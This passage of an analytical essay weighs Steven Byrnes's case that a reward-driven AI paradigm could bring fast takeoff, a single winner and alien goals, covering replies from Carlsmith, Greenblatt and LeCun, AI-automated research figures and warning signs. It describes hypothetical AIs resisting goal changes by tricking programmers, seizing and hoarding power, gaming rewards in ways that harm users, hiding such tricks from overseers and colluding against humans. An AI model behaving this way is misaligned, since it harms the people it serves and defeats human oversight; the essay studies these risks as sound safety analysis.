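People are an obvious counterexample, since by Byrnes's own account the human brain learns by reward, yet most people are not ruthless. He replies that evolution gave people social instincts, which he thinks would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code to write down. Some people lack those instincts, and he cites psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and only made them better at faking it. So the human example shows that a learner driven by reward can be kind, but not that a programmer would produce a kind one without knowing how to write those instincts.

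In his own research, Byrnes tries to find out what those lines are. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes two inborn rewards that he thinks produce much of human decency. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. Approval Reward does the same for the friend's feelings about oneself, and he thinks it grows into pride, a wish to keep promises and respect for other people's preferences. He would leave out the versions people feel towards enemies, which make them enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

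A superintelligence motivated by sympathy alone would be a disaster, because a system that wanted only to increase human pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes therefore thinks a safe system would also need something like Approval Reward, so that it would take pride in being honest and in letting people live as they choose.

He worries that this could still fail. The system might care about the wrong beings. People disagree over whether bees have feelings that matter, and a machine with similar drives might leave out humans or spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its desire to get results might also gradually crowd out its pride in behaving well.

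The remaining worry is that human decency may depend on the risk of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed, but a superintelligence could tell lies that nobody would ever discover. But he also argues that people can care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, whose opinion they can't improve by deceiving or brainwashing anyone. He says he went back and forth for a long time on whether the problem is real.

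If this research succeeded, the resulting system would be superhuman but would not have alien goals, because its goals would come from human motives even though it never learned to imitate people. But Byrnes assumes that by the time anyone needed his answer, other groups would be at most a year or two behind, and he thinks that situation would probably end in human extinction.

Byrnes is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because they compare AI development to evolution differently. Evolution shaped human drives, and those drives then shaped what each person wants. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as expecting AI developers to face both steps, and so to control an AI's goals only very indirectly. Byrnes expects programmers to write the drives directly, which leaves one step that can go wrong instead of two.

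He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about results, and that more than one set of goals would be acceptable. For example, a superintelligence might take power and then hand it to a human institution. One reader objected that Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky, who never claimed that AIs could care only about the distant future. Byrnes added a note to his essay acknowledging the objection.

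### Whether human text would keep a hybrid's goals human

Greenblatt expects developers to use language models as components of any new system that learns from reward. He agrees that the two approaches can differ greatly in how hard they are to make safe, but he thinks many safety techniques would carry over, such as training on human ratings, studying a network's internal workings, and restricting what an untrusted AI can do. If he is right, the new system could start with a good deal of human-like motivation.

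Byrnes bases his answer on his sealed-box thought experiment. He thinks the models' new ideas would have to be selected by their results, and that the influence of the original human text would fade as new knowledge accumulated. If each century of learning replaced a tenth of the remaining influence, about half would be left after seven centuries and 1 percent after 44.

This argument is convincing for knowledge, but values don't have to fade at the same rate. A fifty-year-old doctor knows little medicine that her parents taught her, yet she may have kept their values, which influenced what she studied and whom she admired. If a model with human-like motives judged its own new ideas, those motives could similarly shape what replaced the old text. If the ideas were instead selected by profit or test scores, nothing would protect those motives. The safety of a hybrid therefore depends a lot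 on how it selects which lessons to keep.

A reader of Byrnes's essay asked whether a model could learn by imitation how people learn, including the social instincts that guide them. Byrnes doubts it. He imagines a model that reads the diaries of a thousand people who each spend a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks the model would learn category theory and the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not how to master an unrelated subject that nobody had written about. Someone could test a small version of this by training a model on many such diaries and then having it try to learn a subject absent from its training text.

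### Whether safe AI needs human motives

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI trained with today's methods will have a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives will take over and create a world people would find worthless. Carlsmith replied to the book shortly before he joined Anthropic. He accepts that the motives may well be strange, but denies that they must lead to disaster.

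Carlsmith says that only an AI with unlimited power to shape the future would need perfect values. He wants AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. The motives that matter most here are about the AI's own actions, like a person's refusal to lie. Such a person won't lie today even if being honest will lead her to tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. An AI could have a reliable aversion like this without thinking as people do. Image recognition programs make some mistakes no person would make, yet people can often rely on them.

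He notes that the older argument for takeover applies even to an AI with perfect values, since more power would let it do more good. Human-like goals are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of safety he wants.

In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI tries to seize power depends on how much it wants power, how strongly it objects to the steps involved, how much it fears failing, and how satisfied it would be otherwise. If an AI would gain 10 units of whatever it values from taking control, but its aversion to the necessary deception counts for 30, it would refrain. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so even a slight wish for power would be enough.

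He concedes that a superintelligence might have very many routes to power, so if its aversions blocked 49 of 50, it could take the last one. He also concedes that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them in AIs smarter than people. His optimism is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which people could use to help make later systems safe. That plan needs a period in which AI is useful but can't yet overpower everyone, and Byrnes expects the new paradigm to provide almost no such period.

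Part of Carlsmith's case also depends on human text. Pretraining teaches a model what honesty and helpfulness mean before developers try to shape its motives, so they can train it toward concepts it already has. Natural selection couldn't directly instill the goal of spreading one's genes, because people had no such concept until recently. A system trained on reward from the start would acquire its goals and its concept of honesty at the same time, so its developers would lose this advantage.

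Byrnes agrees with Carlsmith that an AI can care about more than final results. He describes an AI that wants a certain person to end up with power, which might lock him somewhere safe, gather all the power it could, and hand it over years later. An AI that wanted him to keep power the whole time would have to let him correct it. A reader replied that aversions may not survive when an AI builds its successor. Someone who can't bear to pick up insects is happy to build a machine that does it, and an AI averse to killing might likewise build a successor that isn't.

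Whether current language models already have alien goals is still disputed. Carlsmith finds strange motives plausible but says that the models' known misbehaviour has mostly served goals people can recognise.

### LeCun's objectives and guardrails

LeCun claims that his designs would be safer than language models. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said they would be controllable and safe "by design not by fine-tuning". LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, showed how this would work. As in his 2022 paper, the system searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The lecture divides that cost into two parts:

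total cost = task cost of the final state + sum of the guardrail costs at each step

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup. The shortest path has a task cost of 2 but passes close to a toddler, which adds a guardrail cost of 50. A longer path has a task cost of 5 and no guardrail cost. The robot adds up the costs and takes the longer path, because 5 is less than 52. A language model has no separate step like this, and training only makes a bad answer less likely.

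LeCun's design has an advantage here because engineers could read and change its cost functions. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that they could also inspect the system's predictions much more easily than a language model's reasoning, because the system plans explicitly and its world model only predicts. It also notes that LeCun's 2022 paper doesn't specify the guardrails.

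He has since named some in a LinkedIn post, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. He said that the two most important guardrails are submission to humans and empathy, and that systems would also need many simple ones, such as not running people over. The simple ones are fairly easy to express as cost functions, but submission and empathy are much harder.

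In his 2022 paper, LeCun suggests motivating empathy by making the system feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans. Byrnes quotes the passage in his reply, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The proposal is very close to Sympathy Reward without Approval Reward, and Byrnes's heroin example applies directly. A planner that scored well when people looked joyful would have a reason to drug them.

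Searching through many plans also makes it more likely that a harmful one gets past the guardrails. If the world model wrongly predicts that one harmful plan in a thousand is harmless, a search through 100,000 harmful plans will find about a hundred that get past. Some of these may have a lower task cost than any plan that is actually safe, in which case the system would choose one of them. Better world models would make such errors rarer, but longer searches would find more of them.

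In the lecture, LeCun also advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning except when a plan fails to produce the predicted result, and then to use it only to adjust the world model or the critic (another name for the value function). This would remove only part of the danger. Byrnes considers planning algorithms ruthless for the same reason as reward learners, because both search for whatever scores best. A planner with a critic that learns from its mistakes also closely resembles Byrnes's description of the brain.

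Another of LeCun's arguments doesn't depend on the details of his design. According to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he says people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He argues that the cleverest person in a company is often not the boss, and that evolution gave people a drive for dominance that engineers needn't give to machines. Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes his prediction that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview about AI in science, he compared future AI systems to PhD students who are better at research than their supervisor and said that "we will still be their boss". He added that the comparison isn't exact, because a PhD student is eventually supposed to become independent.

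LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't imply a wish for power, but Byrnes's argument doesn't require one. Suppose an AI wants only to cure cancer and sees that its programmer is about to change its goals. If it lets her, it will stop working on cancer and a cure will become less likely, so tricking her serves its goal. Gaining money or making copies of itself would too. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. It arises when a system cares about the distant future, so whether it would be a problem for LeCun's design depends on how far into the future the system's goals extend.

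### What this means for each proposal

A language model with continual learning would start with motives derived from human writing. The main risk is that what it learns later would change them. Suppose an insurance company's model learns from every claim it handles, and the company rewards it for the number of claims it closes. It could learn to discourage people from pursuing valid claims, even though a pretrained model might have treated them fairly. Its motives would probably change more slowly if it learned from careful human review. Byrnes expects companies to rely more on reward because that is how the models would become more capable, so he doesn't consider language models with continual learning safe either.

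The public part of Sutskever's proposal wouldn't make a system's goals any more human, because a better value function would help the system pursue any reward, good or bad. He has also suggested that developers might avoid building a reinforcement learning agent in the usual sense. If the resulting system could still be useful, this would remove part of Byrnes's argument.

Chollet's program synthesis gives the system very little room for goals of its own, since a person supplies each problem. A program might fit the examples by accident, but that would be an error, not scheming. Byrnes does not object to ruthless AI that only plays chess or designs chips. His argument would apply if developers built a program synthesis system that also chose its own problems and planned months ahead, since it would then need some lasting measure of what was worth doing.

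The systems that LeCun's company has built so far also have short-lived goals, which end when the robot reaches the state in the user's picture. These systems resemble Carlsmith's instruction-followers more than the AI in the classic scenario. The full 2022 design instead tries to minimise a built-in cost over the long run. If LeCun's company built it without solving the problem of empathy and submission, it would face the danger Byrnes describes.

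Silver and Sutton's agents are the most at risk of having alien goals, because rewards based on measured results are behaviorist in Byrnes's sense. If their fitness assistant were rewarded for lowering the user's resting heart rate, it could encourage exercise, but it might also persuade the user to take a drug that slows the heart or to wear the sensor incorrectly. People would notice such tricks in a weak assistant and correct the reward, but a much more capable assistant could hide them.

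Byrnes's brain-like AGI would be just as prone to alien goals if its programmers used a simple reward, but much less so if they managed to reproduce human social drives. The case for alien goals is therefore strongest for a system that learns from experience, has lasting goals, and is rewarded based on outside measurements. It weakens as more of the system's motivation comes from people, through their writing or through drives copied from the human brain.

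## Whether the three features would return together

The arguments for alien goals and for a sudden arrival are both strongest for an experience learner, a system that learns from reward without imitating people. Because one property of the new method can make a fast takeoff, a single winner and alien goals all more likely, multiplying their separate probabilities will probably underestimate the chance of the older scenario, which combines all three.

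### One cause for several outcomes

Suppose three neighbours have cellars beside a river, and each cellar floods one year in ten. If the floods were independent, all three would flood in the same year once in a thousand years. But if all three flood whenever the river bursts its banks, and only then, they flood together one year in ten. Multiplying the three probabilities would then give an answer a hundred times too low, even though each one is correct.

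In Byrnes's scenario, the lack of imitation is a common cause of all three features. A system that doesn't imitate people has no long period of being weak but useful, so it arrives suddenly. Rivals see nothing worth copying until late, which gives the leader more time without competitors. The system's motives also come from its reward function instead of from human writing. Someone who accepts the premise about imitation therefore has reason to think all three features are more likely.

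The three features could also become less likely together. If developers found that they couldn't make the new system useful without a great deal of human text, weaker versions would probably appear early, rivals would notice them, and the system's motives would start out closer to human ones.

Low training cost is a less reliable common cause of the three features. It speeds up takeoff because companies already own far more chips than the method needs. It may also make alien goals more likely, since a developer who gets strong results cheaply has less reason to mix in human text. But it also lets many groups train their own systems, which makes a single winner less likely once the method is known.

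### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, though they follow the direction of the arguments about each feature. Suppose a paradigm shift happens, with a 50 percent chance of being an addition to language models, a 30 percent chance of being a new architecture, and a 20 percent chance of being an experience learner.

| Kind of shift | Chance of this kind | Fast takeoff | One winner, if takeoff is fast | Alien goals | All three, given this kind |
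|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition to language models | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.6% |
| New architecture | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Experience learner | 20% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 28.8% |

The last column is the product of the three before it, so for an experience learner it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288. Weighting each row by the chance of that kind of shift and adding the results gives 0.003 + 0.007 + 0.058 = 0.068, or about 7 percent. Experience learners account for 85 percent of this total, although only one shift in five is of that kind.

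The chance of all three features returning together is about 7 percent. Treating the system's goals as independent of the other two features would give only about 4 percent, which is the 11 percent chance of a fast takeoff with one winner multiplied by the 35 percent chance of alien goals, both across all kinds of shift. That estimate is too low because it ignores the common cause. About two-thirds of the fast takeoffs with one winner involve experience learners, which have alien goals 80 percent of the time.

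With the same numbers, if a fast takeoff began and outsiders didn't know what kind of system had caused it, their estimate of the chance of alien goals would rise from 35 percent to 54 percent. The takeoff would be a sign that the system was probably an experience learner, though speed itself doesn't make a system's goals any stranger.

If the chances of the three kinds are instead 30, 20 and 50 percent, the total rises from 6.8 percent to 15.1 percent. These totals assume that a shift happens, so they must be multiplied by the chance of a shift. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a shift and accepts the original mix gets 0.9 × 6.8, or about 6 percent. Someone who thinks a shift is only 50 percent likely but expects the mix with more experience learners gets 0.5 × 15.1, or about 7.5 percent. The second person has more reason to worry about the older scenario, despite being much less confident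 of a shift.

The kind of shift therefore matters more than whether one occurs. In this example, an experience learner is 48 times as likely as an addition to language models to bring back all three features, while raising the probability of a shift from 50% to 100% only doubles the overall probability that all three return.

The example still treats the features as unrelated within each kind of shift. Suppose half of all experience learners also train on some human data, which lowers their chance of a fast takeoff to 40 percent and of alien goals to 65 percent, while the other half have chances of 80 and 95 percent. The averages stay the same, but the chance that an experience learner has all three features rises from 29 to 31 percent. So the table already includes most of the connection between the features. Uncertainty about the inputs matters much more. Halving the chance that an experience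 learner takes off fast would lower the original total from 7 percent to 4.

Greenblatt also gives separate estimates for the two questions. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that there is only about a 30 percent chance that superintelligence will come basically from scaling language models, though he says he feels confused about this. He therefore thinks some important change is more likely than not. But he puts the chance of the small-team version of the older scenario at about 3 percent, and he doubts that even a method very different from language models would be brain-like. He and Byrnes disagree more about what will replace current methods than about whether those methods will change.

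### Whether AI would find the new method

The example leaves out what the world would look like when the shift came. Some researchers who expect steady progress think language models will soon do much of AI research and will discover any new paradigm themselves. The discovery would then be one more step in a continuous process in which AI improves AI. One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that language models would have to surpass human researchers first, maybe by a good deal. The new method would then arrive in a world that powerful AI had already changed.

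Byrnes has two replies. First, he doesn't expect this to happen. He thinks language models will probably help the people who find the new method, but only as other research tools have, such as Google or PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. He admits that when he polled his followers on X, most rated language models a bigger help to programmers than existing specialised code editors, although a substantial minority disagreed.

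He also replies that he isn't sure he would care if language models did find the method. He considers the period before the shift a lesser problem, and most safety researchers are already working on it. He wants to prepare for what comes after the shift.

This second reply is convincing about goals, because if an AI researcher designed a system that learned from reward, someone would still have to write a reward function that didn't make the system ruthless. The reply is weaker on speed and the single winner, because both depend on what the rest of the world can do at the time. If several companies had AI researchers of similar ability, those researchers might find the method at about the same time, and a company that came second could use its own to copy the first. But a company that found the method early and kept it secret could put thousands of AI researchers to work on it.

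### How much AI research AI systems do

Byrnes wrote his first reply in 2025, and AI companies have since published figures relevant to it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. It uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

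Claude worked at AL4 in 26 percent of this research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude was at least a close collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it didn't reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the estimates on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for measuring this, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems judge work done by AI.

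OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports broadly similar figures. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, counting a day as eight hours. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

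These figures also don't measure how much faster research is going. If AI did 80 percent of a project instantly and people did the remaining 20 percent at their usual speed, the project would go only five times as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says that computing power also limits their work.

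Deciding what to try may be both the hardest part of research to automate and the part that matters most for a new paradigm. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose.

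That gap may be closing. Anthropic asks each model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. A skilled person needs four to eight hours for a 4-fold speedup. Anthropic also showed its models research sessions from just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.5. That improvement is informative, but Anthropic picked moments when researchers had made a mistake, so the 64 percent doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do.

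Outsiders have checked few of these claims. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, which argued that the company's models posed very little risk of automating research because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and how hard such questions are to judge. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had also become too easy for the models.

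METR's review covers an older model and doesn't verify the figures from September. It does give a reason to be cautious about the evidence a company gathers on its own models, and Anthropic now plans to let outside evaluators check its measurements from inside the company. METR also raised the point that AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all of it. This applies to Byrnes's reply, because a new method might then come much sooner even if people still came up with the key idea.

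Byrnes could answer that the companies mostly measure how well language models improve other language models. He has compared today's AI to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to rockets. Better heat shields are essential for rockets but don't help aeroplanes, and designing better aeroplanes doesn't necessarily teach anyone how to build a rocket.

On this evidence, language models are already more than research tools like Google, since they can complete most of a research task from one instruction. But no published figure shows them finding a new learning method, or even choosing a promising direction by themselves. Thousands of agents would help a great deal in finding a new method if researchers are held back by the number of small experiments they have time to run, but much less, until the agents' judgement improved, if what's missing is a single idea that nobody has thought of.

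### Whether language models would help defenders

Companies that build these models argue that automated research would also make AI safer. OpenAI writes that an automated researcher could work on alignment, secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. This resembles Christiano's hope that well-behaved AI systems will use up the opportunities that a hostile one would exploit. OpenAI adds that it doesn't know how to get safely to fully self-improving AI, and can't assume that safety research will keep pace.

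Byrnes has a stronger objection to relying on the new systems for alignment work. He thinks that by the time they could help, it would be much easier for them to invent superintelligence. He expects that to take only a little more experimenting, while alignment would still need new ideas about problems nobody had met before. He also argues that a system with bad motives would have no reason to solve alignment properly. At best it would try to impress its developers, and people have often been impressed by alignment ideas that were wrong.

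These arguments apply less to language models, which would exist before the shift. Byrnes is happy to use them for safety research but doubts that they will become capable enough to do it without people. A problem for his critics is that language models may not speed up safety research as much as the search for a new learning method. Researchers can often tell that a learning method works because its score goes up, but they have no such score for whether a superintelligence would be trustworthy. If language models improve fastest at work that a computer can check, they could become good at finding the new method before they become good at making it safe.

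Companies also choose how to divide the extra effort. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power for safety, and about 12 percent of the part that AI systems used for their own research. Business Today reports that the company considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety work depends more on people than on computing power. If automation multiplied all research by ten and safety's share stayed at 6 percent, safety would get ten times as much computing power but still only about one-sixteenth as much as everything else.

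Defenders would also need to know that a new method existed. Carlsmith has proposed using AI to make AI safer, to assess its risks and to restrain its development. Byrnes sees a dilemma if the method needs little computing power. Once word got out, many groups would race to build the system, leaving no time for this work. But if the developers kept quiet, outsiders couldn't evaluate the system or do alignment research on it. Tests would also go out of date, because a system that keeps learning might work out by Friday what it failed to understand on Monday. Work that defenders can do without knowing the method, such as repairing software, would avoid most of these problems, but only if they did enough of it in advance.

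The spread of language models would help a new method in other ways. One reader of Byrnes's essay estimated in 2025 that a training run of 3×10²³ operations, by his reckoning roughly a human lifetime of learning, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 within five years. Many more people could then afford to experiment at that scale. Byrnes also expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed. He thinks the AGIs could therefore survive without people almost as soon as they existed, which would remove one reason for them to keep people alive.

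Restrictions on language models might even push resources towards other methods. After OpenAI tightened its controls on its Astra models on 7 August 2026, the computing power used to train them fell by 59 percent the following week, but about 85 percent of that loss was taken up by other models. This shows how quickly a company can find another use for idle chips, though it isn't evidence of a move to a new paradigm, because the other models were probably language models too. Byrnes worries that public campaigns against language models will similarly push people towards other methods. He says researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can present themselves as allies of these campaigns.

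Greenblatt's estimates suggest that automating AI research would make a sudden jump more likely. He puts the chance of such a jump at 10 percent before AI can fully automate AI research, and at about 20 percent over the whole period up to superintelligence. About half of the total chance therefore falls after full automation, in a period he expects to be fairly short. He lists more computing power, more research and AI automation as reasons to take such jumps seriously.

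A jump in that period would be less likely to leave one winner, since rivals would have AI researchers too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capable language models raised the chance that an experience learner takes off fast from 60 to 80 percent, but lowered the chance of one winner from 60 to 40 percent. With alien goals still at 80 percent, the chance of all three features would fall slightly, from 29 to 26 percent. But the chance of a fast takeoff with alien goals and several winners would double, from 19 to 38 percent. People might not be any safer with several winners because, as Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2008, AIs that didn't care about humans could still agree among themselves to push humans aside.

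## What would show that such a shift is under way

For the older scenario to happen, language models would have to fall short, someone would have to find a better method, and a fast takeoff, a single winner and alien goals would have to follow. Each step would leave evidence, some of it before anyone had built a superintelligence.

| Step | What would count for it | What would count against it | Who could see it first |
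|---|---|---|---|
| Language models fall short | Scores flatten on many kinds of work while companies spend more | Scores keep rising, even on work a computer can't check | The companies, from training figures they seldom publish |
| A new method works | It matches language models with far less data or computation, or its lead grows with each larger run | Its lead stays the same or shrinks in larger runs | Any research group with a few chips |
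| Takeoff is fast | A small team covers years of progress in months without copying anyone | Weak versions sell for years before strong ones appear | The team, and perhaps the firm that rents it chips |
| One developer pulls ahead | Its researchers stop publishing, and nobody reproduces their results | Rivals reproduce the results within months | Anyone who follows the research papers |
| Goals are alien | Removing human text from training costs no ability | Systems without human text stay far weaker | Developers who train both versions |

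### Measuring the signs

Flat benchmark scores are the weakest sign of a shift. Scores also flatten when models reach a benchmark's ceiling, and Byrnes's method could arrive while language models were still improving. However, Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that leading companies won't risk a new method until scaling stops producing gains, so outsiders could take a slowdown as a sign that those companies were about to look for one. A slowdown would give no warning of a new method from a small team that had never invested in language models.

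A steeper slope, meaning that the new method's saving in computation grows with every larger run, is more informative than a constant saving. Researchers can test for this by training the old and new methods at several sizes.

This test takes little computing power. The transformers that Gundlach and colleagues compared with LSTMs had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and a modern data-centre chip running at full speed could finish the largest run in about 17 minutes.

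The test doesn't work for a system that never predicts text, because such a system's errors measure something different from a language model's. Observers would instead have to compare how much experience each system needs to learn the same task. ARC-AGI-3 does this by counting the actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game.

On Epoch's index, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so a team that took its own system from 120 to 155 in six months would have made roughly two and a half years of progress at that rate. But followers also move quickly, because they can learn from the leaders. Such a jump would therefore be a sign of a paradigm shift only if the team passed the leaders or used a method they lack.

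When researchers stop publishing, it can be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He suspected a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) similarly argues that so few people can advance the frontier today that a government might struggle to recruit them secretly. Such signs are more useful for detecting a large programme than a team of fifteen, and AI companies also keep quiet for ordinary commercial reasons.

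The last sign would be a developer training one system with human text and another without, and finding that both did equally well. The second system's motives would not need to come from human writing, though they could still resemble human motives if programmers had written human-like social drives into its reward function, as Byrnes hopes to do.

### Four past cases

Earlier advances give some idea of how reliable these signs are.

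| Case | Older method falls short | New method | Speed | One winner | Human data unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2017 | No | Yes, for data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Yes, inside OpenAI | Yes, at large scale | In part | For four months | In part |
| ARC-AGI-3 jump, 2026 | No | Unclear | Yes, on one test | No | No |

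Evidence of the shift to transformers was available as soon as Google's researchers published the architecture in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" reported that a small transformer translated English into German better than Google's recurrent system, after about a seventh of the training computation. Recurrent networks were still improving, and Google had adopted them for its translation service only the year before.

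It was harder to see how much the transformer would matter. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer without the later refinements had almost the same slope as a modern one, so the steeper slope was probably already detectable in 2017. But they knew what to look for and had years of advice on how to train both networks well. They warn that some inventions might even make small models worse.

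Years later, estimates of the transformer's value still differed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put it at nearly two years of ordinary progress. The 77-fold compute saving that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017 compute budgets would equal a little over four years at the same pace.

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero showed three of the five signs. They needed no human games, they outperformed the systems that had used them, and AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program after four hours of training. That short training still took enormous computing power, since DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips to generate the practice games. DeepMind also published its method, and Facebook had a strong open version of the Go system within a year.

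AlphaZero showed more of the signs than any of the other cases, yet nine years later nobody has used its method to build a general system without human text. The signs were misleading about general AI because the method depended on a perfect simulator. They would be much stronger evidence of a shift if they appeared in business or laboratory research.

Reasoning models gave outsiders less warning. OpenAI's pretraining had improved slowly since 2022, but outsiders did not see the company's figures until November 2026, two years after o1. Small experiments might also have missed the method. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning on checkable problems seems to work very poorly in small models, because training needs some successes to reinforce. With 16 attempts at each problem, a small model that succeeds on one attempt in 10,000 would have at least one success to learn from on about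 one problem in 600. A larger model that succeeds on one attempt in five would have one on 97 percent of problems.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although each answer costs more. At one doubling every eight months, a tenfold increase equals a little over two years of progress. DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI, whose secrecy had looked like the start of a lasting lead.

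DeepSeek's R1-Zero was also a weak sign of a shift away from human data, since only its reasoning stage was trained without human examples. The model's written reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek added readable examples when training R1.

GPT-6 Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3 is the hardest case to classify. Astra learned the games in fewer actions than most people needed, which might be a sign of a better learning method. But ARC Prize tested a finished model, so its results can't show whether OpenAI had changed how the model learns. Astra was also expensive to run, at about $26,000 for its best run on the Standard harness. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for games they finished.

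### False alarms

Astra's scores also show how much of an apparent jump can come from the test conditions. On the Standard harness, it scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum. This 45-point spread is nearly as wide as the 55-point gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2 percent, about twice its score at low effort.

Launch reports that mixed up the two harnesses made the rise look like 92 points instead of 55. As TNW pointed out, Astra's higher-scoring run was the cheaper one, so readers couldn't tell from the cost that the conditions had changed.

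A model may become harder to separate from its harness. In another setup, Astra could run its own code and wrote map readers, search programs and planners for each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. If a later model builds most of its own harness, a better score could reflect better learning, better programming or both.

Contaminated tests cause a different error. Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of a benchmark on its own, but its training data contained the answers to 30 percent of the problems. It will answer that 30 percent from memory and solve 40 percent of the rest, scoring 58 percent. The extra 18 points would disappear on new problems. Byrnes's proposed test, a programming language kept off the internet, would avoid this error.

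Developers can also train for a particular kind of test without seeing its answers. The version of o3 that impressed Chollet in December 2024 was trained on three-quarters of his organisation's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but outsiders couldn't tell at the time how much of the score came from a better way of learning and how much from practice. Tests in an unfamiliar format are a better check, provided nobody has had time to prepare for them.

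False alarms about scaling slopes usually come from comparison with a weak baseline, because researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the old one. Gundlach and colleagues mention a simple training procedure that researchers long considered far inferior for transformers, until a later study found only a small gap with the right settings. They acknowledge that more careful tuning of the LSTM might also shrink the transformer's advantage.

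Gains can shrink in larger runs too. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor training text helped small models, but the benefit fell as computation grew, until it was best not to filter at all. A new method should therefore beat a well-tuned rival at three or more sizes, by a growing margin, before anyone treats its scaling trend as a sign of a shift.

### If the method looks irrelevant until the end

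Byrnes would expect most of the signs to come too late, since he thinks the method will seem irrelevant until two years or less before superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he adds that its developers probably won't deploy it, perhaps not even within their own company. A project that needs few chips has little need for early revenue, and preparing the current version for customers would take engineers away from building a much better one. The developers might also worry that the system is unsafe, or that it could be conscious if it works like a brain.

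This would remove the signs that depend on products, customers or public benchmarks. Small experiments would stay visible as long as researchers kept publishing them.

An early sign could be a simulated cortex that learns unfamiliar games in about as many attempts as a person. Byrnes says that the simulations built to support current theories of the cortex have no practical use, so this would be a large step beyond them.

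Byrnes's example of the deaf children in Nicaragua suggests another test. Researchers could place several small AI learners in a shared virtual world, train them without any human language on tasks that require cooperation, and see whether they invent a grammar.

A commercial sign may appear in robotics, where Byrnes allows that an early version might earn money. If one program could learn to operate many different robots within hours, as people do, without an engineer adapting it, that would be evidence for his claim that a single design can learn any job.

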